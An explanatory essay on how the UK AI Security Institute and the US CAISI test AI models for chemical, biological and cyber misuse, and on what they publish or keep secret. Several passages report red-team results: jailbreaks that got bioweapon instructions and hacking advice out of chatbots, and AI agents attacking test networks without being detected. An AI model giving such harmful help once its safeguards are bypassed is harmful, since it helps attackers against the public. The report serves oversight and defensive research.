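# Publishing government research on AI misuse: openness and secrecy in chemical, biological and cyber testing

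## The government bodies that test AI for misuse, and their two audiences

Several governments employ scientists to find out whether AI systems could help people do serious harm. The two bodies most relevant here are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Both bodies test the most capable AI models, often before their public release, to see whether the models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or attack a computer network.

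These bodies' findings interest two very different audiences. One is the public, including the researchers, doctors and network engineers who would have to respond to a new danger. The other is the staff of intelligence agencies and defence laboratories, who know a great deal about weapons and hacking and mostly work in secret. Attackers can learn from the same findings that defenders use as a warning.

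### Openness and secrecy in the founding paper

AISI has faced a tension between openness and secrecy from the start. British ministers presented the plan for the institute to Parliament in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). They promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world", but they also wrote that only governments can evaluate AI on matters of national security, because those evaluations "require access to very sensitive knowledge". The paragraph on national security also gives "publicly accountable evaluations" as a reason for the state to do this work.

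Ministers had a sound reason for each commitment. In 2023 AI companies ran most of the tests on their own models, and nobody outside could verify the results. An independent tester solves that problem only if others can see its findings. But judging whether a chatbot's advice about a weapon would work takes specialist knowledge, and many of the people who have it work in defence laboratories and intelligence agencies and are legally bound to secrecy. The department therefore wrote that AISI would draw on "the specialist expertise of the defence and national security community".

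The paper later narrows its promise of openness. AISI would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public, and it would pass evaluation results to other countries where it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Ministers did not say how to judge what was appropriate or who would decide, and much of the later argument about publication is about what the word means.

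### What the testers do

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or of how well its protections work. For example, a tester could give a model fifty cake recipes with a mistake in each and count the mistakes it finds. AISI does not pass or fail the systems it evaluates. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in 2023 that the institute would not declare any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

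The department's top early priority for AISI was *dual-use* capabilities, meaning those that people can use for good or harm. These included help with cyber-crime and with biological or chemical science.

An AI system's raw test score is weak evidence of danger, because people with bad intentions can already use libraries and search engines. Testers therefore try to measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a stated baseline, such as internet search alone. If 40 of 100 beginners bake a decent sponge cake using internet search, and 60 of another 100 do so using a chatbot, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The uplift would probably have been larger if the first group had worked with no help at all, so readers can't interpret an uplift figure without knowing the baseline.

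Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they often use a *proxy task*, a harmless task that needs similar skills. Specialists have to judge how far success at the proxy task carries over to making a weapon, and they can disagree.

Results also depend on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A model that gets the quantities wrong for a cake for thirty people may get them right when given a calculator and asked to show its working. A low score can result from hurried testing as easily as from a weak model. The founding paper listed underestimating AI systems among the problems AISI might study.

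*Safeguards* are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters. For example, a homework tutor might explain long division but refuse to complete a pupil's exam. Testers examine safeguards separately from capability, since a model may be able to give dangerous help and still refuse to. Publishing exactly how a safeguard failed helps the engineers who have to repair it, but it also helps anyone who wants to get round it.

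### AISI's ties to the security services

AISI does this work with partners that rarely publish. Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, named them in a statement to Parliament in February 2025 (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). His list included the Laboratory for AI Security Research; the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation; and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security and part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. He also announced a new AISI team on criminal misuse, which would work jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

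The staff have a similar mixture of backgrounds. In the first half of 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, as its interim director. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, who was both chief technology officer and an adviser to the Prime Minister, had run OpenAI's governance team. She gave up both government posts at the end of September 2026 to become AISI's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The advisory board includes national security figures and machine learning researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

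More than 100 technical staff work under these leaders, and they release many of their testing tools for free, including Inspect, a software package for running evaluations. Some of these people come from universities and laboratories where a career depends on publishing, and others come from agencies where unauthorised disclosure is a crime, so they probably don't all have the same instinct about what to do with an alarming result.

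### The change of name in 2025

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Kyle announced that "Security" would replace "Safety" in the institute's name. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

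Ministers presented the new name as a clearer label for the same work. Kyle told Parliament that it reflected priorities the team had always had. AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, also said, in remarks carried by the news site DIGIT, that the team had focused on security from the start and that its partnership with the national security community was now deepening.

The founding paper confirms that weapons and cyber-attacks were among the Institute's first priorities in 2023. A spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told UKTN, a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". But the department had named AI's impact on society, including "biased outputs and reasoning", as one of four areas for early evaluations. The government kept the security work in the original remit and dropped much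 of the rest.

The government's description of its readers also shifted in emphasis towards the closed audience. In 2023 ministers had spoken of making the work available to the world. In 2025 Kyle told Parliament that the government would share the research with "our allies", though he did not withdraw the older promise. In December of that year the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* still listed transparency and public understanding as aims of AISI's reporting.

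Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, was among the critics of the move. He called it a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics and told UKTN that security and transparency reinforce each other. But his main worry was who examines the data that companies use to train their models, which is only loosely related to publishing weapons tests.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, saw the partnership with Dstl as a turn towards military uses of AI. She warned that officials could, "under the banner of security", scrutinise systems superficially and clear them before they were ready. She wanted evaluators whom nobody could accuse of being too close to industry. If she is right about the danger, secrecy makes it worse, because outsiders cannot tell that a test was superficial if they cannot see it.

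### Money, powers and a new home

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is well funded by the standards of AI testing. The government put an initial £100 million into its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year. According to *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025 and is the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards.

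The founding paper states that AISI "is not a regulator". When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government would give it statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the department that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by expert regulators. AISI therefore sees unreleased models only when developers agree to show them. In September 2026, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

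For most of its life, the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister, though sources differ on the date of the move. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that the government announced the move on 21 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet dated 22 July, says responsibility for AISI "will move". The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, dated 24 July, also uses the future tense, but gives the destination as the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two destinations are compatible because that office houses core Cabinet Office functions.

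None of these documents gives the date the transfer took effect. By September a Cabinet Office spokesperson was answering LBC's questions about the AI Security Institute, whose official page now places it in the Cabinet Office. The government appears to have announced the move on 21 July 2026 and carried it out, at least in practice, by September.

The move puts AISI closer to the Prime Minister but further from some of its former colleagues. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reported that the minister previously responsible for cyber security went to posts in the culture and business departments.

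### CAISI and its taskforce

The American body, CAISI, is also civilian. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards for industry. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025.

Its route to the secret world is a committee. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024, with the institute in the chair. The founding members were:

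- the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency, which is the closest American equivalent of GCHQ
- the Department of Energy, with ten of the national laboratories it oversees
- the Department of Homeland Security, together with its cyber security agency
- the National Institutes of Health

The agencies contribute expertise and equipment, and carry out joint risk assessments and mock attacks on AI systems. By May 2026 more than ten were taking part.

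That month CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the models can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. According to the announcement, their purposes include better products and a clear understanding "in government" of what AI can do. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, spoke of working in the public interest, but the announcement contains nothing like AISI's promise to the world.

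CAISI does all this on about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. In 2026 it lost two directors, stopped publishing its research and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The new name was in use by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. The name may date from September, since NIST had retitled a topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) by the end of that month. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had begun to report informally to a White House office. Both countries' testers have thus moved closer to the head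 of government within a few months.

### Who should learn what

A finding can pass quickly from one audience to the other. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI. He cited it before a parliamentary committee the next day and asked the institute to publish it that afternoon, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* are broad judgements of almost no use to an attacker, such as the statement that current safety techniques have "significant limitations".

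A detailed result from a weapons or hacking test is different because it may be an *information hazard*, a risk of harm from spreading true information. A note on a front door saying that the family is away for a fortnight is accurate, but it helps a burglar as well as the neighbour who waters the plants. Governments have long dealt with such cases by making information *classified*, which means that law or official rule restricts it to people with security clearance and a need to know. The route of a navy ship's next patrol is one example.

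Classification does not always match hazard. A researcher with no clearance can discover something dangerous that no official has restricted, and an official can classify a document whose release would only embarrass a minister. Classification also does not settle what the testers owe to people without access. The developer may need the exact details of a failure to repair it, while a hospital's network team may need only a warning, but may need it within the week. Voters may want to know whether the danger is growing. AISI and its American counterpart therefore have to decide, for every result, who should learn what and when.

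## What the bodies have published and what they have held back

The UK's AISI and CAISI have been deciding what to share and with whom since 2024, and their publications are the best record of those decisions. AISI's list is much longer. Its blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists nearly a hundred posts from February 2024 to October 2026, on subjects ranging from chatbots' influence on voters to the strength of safeguards.

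A few of these publications matter most for misuse testing. UK AISI published the first results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). That November and December, it published joint reports with its US counterpart on two named models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI then published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025 and the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pools two years of testing, in December 2025. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) published another joint report with AISI, on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI also releases its test software, Inspect, for free.

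| Publication | What a reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Results on five models, May 2024 | Headline results on cyber, chemistry and biology, unsupervised tasks and safeguards | The models' names and versions, and the private questions |
| Joint reports with the US body, 2024 and 2026 | The model and its developer; for Kimi K3, scores on each test | For Kimi K3, transcripts and the names of the strongest US models in the comparison |
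| Inspect, from 2024 | How to build, run and score a test, with dozens of ready-made examples | AISI's private tests |
| Research agenda, May 2025 | Six risk areas, with aims and general methods for most of them | All detail on chemistry and biology, and the full list of methods and aims |
| Trends Report, December 2025 | Average scores and trends across more than 30 systems, often beside human experts' scores | Comparisons of named models or developers, and details of high-risk tasks |

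With the missing questions and *transcripts* (the full records of what a model wrote during a test), another expert could mark the answers again. The missing threat assumptions, such as how much skill and money the imagined attacker has, affect whether a score should alarm anyone. AISI wrote in the research agenda that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and others to identify the most harmful cyber scenarios, but it gave only broad examples, such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

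AISI has been more open about elicitation. The blog index includes a protocol for elicitation experiments, and the Kimi K3 report gives the limit on how much text the model could process per attempt at a simulated attack. Readers can therefore judge roughly how hard the testers tried, at least in cyber.

### The first results

In April 2024 AISI tested five publicly available large language models. The next month it released results with the models labelled Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) called these "headline results", and Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* described them as a selection. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) added that nobody outside AISI knew the models' names or whether they were the latest versions.

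Some findings are almost as useful when the models are identified only by colour. All five models were highly vulnerable to basic *jailbreaks* (ways of asking that get a model past its safeguards), and readers didn't need the models' names to learn that the problem was general. Other findings are much less useful without names. AISI reported that some of the models gave harmful answers even when nobody was trying to get round their safeguards, and a company choosing a chatbot for its staff would have wanted to know which ones.

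Using colours in place of model names hid little from attackers, since anyone could try the leading public models. AISI may simply have wanted to avoid ranking companies whose cooperation it needed.

AISI also withheld the questions behind its chemistry and biology results. It disclosed that it had used more than 600 private questions written by experts, and that the models answered them about as well as people with PhD-level training. Outsiders could conclude that the models knew a lot of science, but could not judge, without seeing the questions, how much of that science would help someone make a weapon.

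### The Trends Report and the reasons for publishing it

In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a post that accompanied the report, UK AISI staff wrote that for the institute's first two years they had "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies". They said they were publishing more because AI was progressing quickly and could transform many parts of people's lives, and the public needed evidence to navigate the changes.

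The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives further reasons for publishing. Besides transparency and public understanding, it lists cutting through "hype and misinformation". It also says AISI's findings give the public "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development", which is closer to a reputational motive. According to the factsheet, the closed audience would continue to receive findings, because AISI's results feed into its daily work with AI companies, national security partners and other countries.

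AISI's report presents averages and trends, which are enough for all of these purposes. AISI wrote that it was illustrating "high-level trends" and did not intend to compare particular models or developers. It withheld the details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse".

AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Human experts scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, and the best models now do much better. AISI has published the models' progress from 2022 to 2025 but none of the questions, so readers can see that scores are rising but can't judge how good the tests are.

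AISI warned that the report omits some of its methods and may generally underestimate the most that models can do. It also said it hoped to release more of its research on how people use models in laboratory work. The report was the first edition, and AISI intends to publish new ones regularly.

AISI has since published more about individual models, at least in cyber. In the spring of 2026 it published evaluations of two named models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in September it reported on how GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated attacks.

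### What AISI says it cannot publish

AISI made the plainest official statement about secrecy in its research agenda, where it wrote that because of the sensitivity of its work "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives". This restriction is broader than withholding dangerous answers. It also covers some of AISI's research questions, so readers cannot know how much of the programme the agenda describes.

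The agenda also shows how secrecy varies by subject. For criminal misuse, AISI printed an example request it puts to models, about hiding financial crime from auditors, and explained how another AI model grades the replies. For cyber, it printed no requests but described the kinds of test, gave the number of automated evaluations (more than 80) and explained how human experts probe a model for skills the automated tests miss. For *dual-use science*, its term for the area that includes chemical and biological weapons, it defined the risk in a sentence and said in a footnote that the document would not cover the details.

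This order is roughly what one would expect if AISI were weighing the possible harm, since advice on embezzlement is less dangerous than advice on a pathogen. Seven months after the footnote, the Trends Report had a chapter on chemistry and biology, and in October 2026 AISI published two posts on AI tools for biology, so the footnote was not a permanent ban on the subject. The agenda gives no test for deciding which details are too sensitive, so readers have to infer one from what AISI publishes.

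In the agenda, AISI also listed three ways it expects its research to have an effect: informing decision-makers in the British and American governments and the national security community, turning findings into international standards, and helping AI companies fix their models. It did not list informing the public, which fits its later admission that it had mostly shared its results with governments and companies.

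AISI continued to withhold research after the Trends Report. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published five months later, reports that AISI publishes some of its research but keeps a lot of it private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies.

### Private questions that are not dangerous

Testers also keep material private for reasons unrelated to weapons. AI models learn from text on the internet, which may include the answers to a published test. If it does, a model's score partly measures memory.

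A *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, is therefore often more useful if its authors hold back the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent example in chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, worked with the renamed American centre on 600 dual-use questions. The company released overall results for about 30 models, the best of which reached roughly 67% accuracy. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the questions had to be new to the models, because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Withholding the questions also keeps potentially sensitive material out of circulation.

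CAISI's private benchmark PortBench asks a model to rewrite ordinary software tools in another programming language. These tasks are no use to a terrorist, so the only reason to keep them private is to stop models from seeing them before the test. CAISI used PortBench to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On a well-known public software benchmark, the model scored 74%, only five points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, which no model could have seen, it scored 44%, 16 points behind Opus.

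Exposure to public questions could explain part of that difference, but probably not all of it, because the two benchmarks test different skills and DeepSeek's model also trailed Opus by 14 points on a public set of hacking puzzles. Still, anyone relying only on the public software benchmark would have thought the models closer than CAISI's private benchmark suggested.

AISI sometimes publishes part of a test and withholds the rest. It published AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), so that other researchers could use it, but withheld some of the tasks. It now uses both the public and withheld tasks to test the safeguards of new models before their release.

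Ownership may be a further obstacle in the US, because CAISI is presumably not free to publish tests that belong to someone else. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update*, a March 2026 briefing, lists access to private benchmarks among the benefits of CAISI's agreements with outside organisations such as Scale AI, RAND and SecureBio.

Officials may withhold test questions only to keep them out of models' training data, so doing this is weak evidence that they thought the questions dangerous. Withholding results is stronger evidence that they wanted secrecy for some reason, because publishing an average score wouldn't raise a model's score on later tests.

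### Naming the model

AISI can report that a safeguard failed without identifying the model. In one test described in the New York Times article, AISI's staff got a chatbot to give instructions for a biological weapon, and the newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name "for safety reasons". The newspaper did name the model in another test, in which the same team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

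From the report of the first failure, the public learns that at least one chatbot's protections against biological misuse can fail. If the report named the chatbot, attackers would know which one to try, and customers and voters would know which company had the problem. The company doesn't need press coverage to learn of the fault, because AISI shares its findings with developers, who try to repair the fault and report back.

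Withholding the name probably gives only modest protection. According to the same article, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so an attacker could try each model on a short list. Not knowing the name would slow the attacker down, which helps most while the developer is still making repairs. Once the repairs work, this argument for anonymity is much weaker. The article does not say whether the name could be released later.

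The difference between the two tests may reflect the possible harm, since a biological weapon could kill far more people than most hacking could. It may also reflect how far each repair had progressed. The newspaper gave no detail beyond its three-word reason.

The post that accompanied the Trends Report leaves out names that would be less obviously dangerous to publish. AISI compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart, and found that its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break the second one's protections against biological misuse. It identified the systems only as Model A and Model B, so readers learn that a developer can make safeguards much stronger in half a year, but not which developer did so. AISI also warned in the post that safeguards can vary hugely between providers. Without the names, a hospital buying a chatbot can't act on that warning,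 and the company with the better safeguards gets no credit from customers.

American reports from July 2026 were inconsistent about naming U.S. models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, compares a Chinese model with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and gives each model's scores. The joint report on Kimi K3, published on 23 July, names Kimi and an older Chinese model in its text but gives only an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Those models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while Kimi completed 17.

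The average is enough to support the finding that Kimi was behind, but a reader cannot tell which American models it includes or whether one of them did much better than the rest.

### CAISI's evaluations and reports

CAISI has published far fewer reports than the more than 40 evaluations it counted in its May 2026 announcement. NIST's news list through that month includes joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 from the end of 2024, a September 2025 report on several DeepSeek models, and a report of 1 May 2026 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI had also published scores for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which brings the total to five public reports on particular models.

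The share published depends on what CAISI was counting. Five out of 40 would be one in eight, but the announcement describes evaluations under agreements with developers and then gives the total for "such evaluations". CAISI needed no agreement to test the Chinese models, which are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. If the 40 were all tests under agreements, the public had seen only the two reports from 2024. But the first DeepSeek report covered several models and might count as several evaluations.

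In May, the Commerce Department took the announcement containing the total off its website without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Copies of the text survive, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* had reported the figure.

The published reports are detailed, and a careful reader can learn a lot from them. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) explained how it combined nine benchmarks into one score. It borrowed a method from school testing that estimates pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the method puts the model's chance of solving the task at

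p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it, and the chance rises as its ability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI converted ability into points, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models.

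Publishing at this level lets outsiders catch discrepancies and ask about them. The GLM-5.2 assessment puts that model's score at 21.4% on a public benchmark for turning software flaws into working attacks, while the Kimi K3 report puts GLM-5.2's score on the same benchmark at 24%. A difference in settings could easily account for the gap.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment gives less detail about biology than about cyber, as does AISI's research agenda. CAISI wrote that its private cyber safeguards test has 30 requests, listed the activities they cover and explained how it tried to get past refusals. It described the matching biology test in two sentences, without giving the number of questions. It did say that the test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. So CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American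 models shows greater willingness to answer, but is little evidence of how much the answers would help anyone.

Neither that assessment nor the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro contains a score for help with chemical or biological weapons. Their science scores come from general benchmarks, such as sets of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. CAISI's agreements with developers cover national security risks, so it has probably run weapons tests whose results only the government and the developers have seen.

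In the record above, every public report since the start of 2025 that is devoted to a single developer's models concerns a Chinese developer. One ordinary explanation is that open-weight models are available to everyone, whereas American companies hand over unreleased products in confidence. But competition is also part of CAISI's job. According to the May announcement, one purpose of the agreements is a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition", and the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro compares both the model's ability and its cost with those of an American model.

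Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote in a letter to the White House that CAISI's research on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models helps companies avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. Companies learn much less from the published reports about the weaknesses of American models, which businesses in the United States are more likely to buy.

White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried in Hindustan Times, yet CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared after that. The GLM-5.2 report has a cover date of 8 July but includes a market value from 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it after the cover date. Officials may have made exceptions for Chinese models, or the instruction may have been less strict than the story implied. Either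 way, CAISI had stopped publishing by November.

### Who approves a publication

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a rule on who decides which findings are released. The British factsheet on the Trends Report explains why the government published the report but not how it cleared the text. CAISI's May announcement does not mention clearance either. Neither document states whether a developer may read a draft about its own model, ask for changes or delay publication.

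In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued its own press release on the Trends Report, so officials outside AISI presumably saw the text in advance. Developers see AISI's findings about their own safeguards, but the public documents don't make clear whether they also have a say in what is published.

Developers control one of the routes by which findings reach the public, because they publish their own safety documents when they release a model. Transformer reported that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. The same documents list none from CAISI. Readers may therefore learn what AISI found through wording chosen by the company that sells the model.

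In the United States, a written rule governs the sharing of some test results. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a classified process, separate from CAISI's own reports, for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. According to Budd's letter, the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share those assessments with AI developers and researchers. The letter does not mention any procedure for publishing them.

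The order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would submit models for testing. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported in August that the White House had met its deadline but had not said publicly what the framework contained or who had seen it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House cyber office then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

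## The case for publishing by default

Without a published rule on who approves a release, a lot depends on what happens when officials are unsure. A body that publishes by default releases each finding unless someone gives a good reason to withhold it. Supporters can accept that some details are too dangerous to publish, but they want the official who asks for secrecy to justify it.

Few people have argued explicitly for publishing by default. Most supporters were objecting to specific cases of silence, usually CAISI's. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal research group, made the broadest argument. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026), he said that decisions about AI safety matter so much to the public that officials should explain them "in the public eye", and that this wasn't happening.

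### Senator Budd's letter

Senator Budd made a narrower request in his June 2026 letter to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Cairncross was among the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

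Budd wrote that open findings help future researchers and nurture "the entire research ecosystem". His reasons were mostly about competition. He said that American companies and independent testers build on CAISI's work, and that its reports show how Chinese models compare with American ones.

He called the National Security Agency's expertise "world-class", warned that foreign states might steal American technology, and wanted the agency and CAISI to work together. His letter is therefore good evidence that someone can want secret work on AI to continue and still object when a civilian tester stops publishing.

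Budd asked officials to allow publication "to the extent possible". The headline of the 30 June press release, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), omits that qualification. It matters because an official who thinks a finding is dangerous can reply that publishing it was not possible, and Budd did not suggest anyone to check that judgement.

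Other official promises have the same gap. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to publish evaluations of political bias in Chinese models "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, quoted that instruction in August when he asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had stopped publishing this work. He also asked what justified blocking its model assessments.

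Some of CAISI's defenders have asked for less than publication by default. OpenAI called in June for the center to have more money and responsibilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company would press President Trump to let CAISI run the government's evaluations. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported that OpenAI's chief executive wanted Congress to pay for more testing but not to make companies seek approval before a release. None of these reports describes OpenAI asking for the results to be public. CAISI can test models without publishing anything, so Congress could grant all of OpenAI's requests without the public seeing any results.

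### Defenders without clearance

Hospital network engineers normally have no security clearance, and neither do most volunteers who maintain free software or most staff at companies that make DNA to order and screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Officials in a small country may have clearance at home but no access to British or American secrets. If the testers don't publish a finding, most of these people will never hear of it.

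Governments sometimes warn defenders privately, but to do this they have to know whom to warn, and nobody has a full list of the people who maintain the world's software. A warning sent to thousands of hospitals is also unlikely to stay secret for long.

AISI's public work on cyber shows some of what such readers can gain. AISI compared open-weight models with the best closed ones and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on AISI's cyber tasks as an Anthropic model released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to the AI research newsletter *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), AISI concluded that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards. A software maintainer could bring forward a security review because of that warning, which doesn't explain how to attack anyone.

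In another post, AISI described using AI agents to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems. Every model found problems worth fixing, and one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A hospital that relies on a similar product now has a reason to test it.

The argument for publishing is strongest when readers can do something about the danger. A warning is worth much less to people who can't protect themselves, and attackers will read it too.

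### Companies as the only source on their own products

Without independent public results, customers have to rely on the company selling a model to tell them whether it is safe. The Associated Press compared this with car safety in the United States, where a government agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. AI companies hire outside evaluators, but they can limit the evaluators' access and disregard their findings. A government tester also depends on companies for early access, but not for money.

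The 2024 joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows what an independent result can add. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the testers used jailbreaks to get "answers that should have been prevented" and found that the model did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but sometimes outperformed them when it had specialist software. Anthropic welcomed the exercise and called independent testing "critical". Its reaction suggests that companies can tolerate some bad publicity, though this news was not very damaging because the testers said that other models had similar weaknesses.

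Independent results can also stop people from dismissing a company's warning as advertising. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that Anthropic at first gave only a limited group of organisations access to Mythos Preview. A sceptic might have suspected the company of exaggerating the model's power. AISI tested the model and reported that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to a network. AISI also warned that its simulated networks were easier targets than real ones. Readers could therefore take the danger seriously without assuming the model could break into a well-defended bank.

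### Evidence for voters

Governments have begun to make major decisions about individual models. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reported that CAISI apparently ran tests days before the Anthropic decision, but that its evaluations seem to have had little influence.

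Voters who have not seen the government's evaluations of AI misuse cannot tell whether officials responded sensibly to a real danger, overreacted to a small one or ignored the evidence. Each case would call for a different response from them.

A group in the U.S. Senate (2026) made a related complaint in August. They wanted Congress and the administration to develop a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" for evaluating models, so that companies and their customers could understand the rules. Like Budd, they were willing to let the government keep some of its reasons secret, and they asked for an unclassified explanation of current policy "with a classified annex if necessary".

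Most voters will never read a technical evaluation, but if it is published, journalists, academics and opposition politicians can read it and argue about it in public. A legislature could instead have a few members with clearance review evaluations in secret, but everyone else would have to trust what those members said.

### Finding mistakes in the tests

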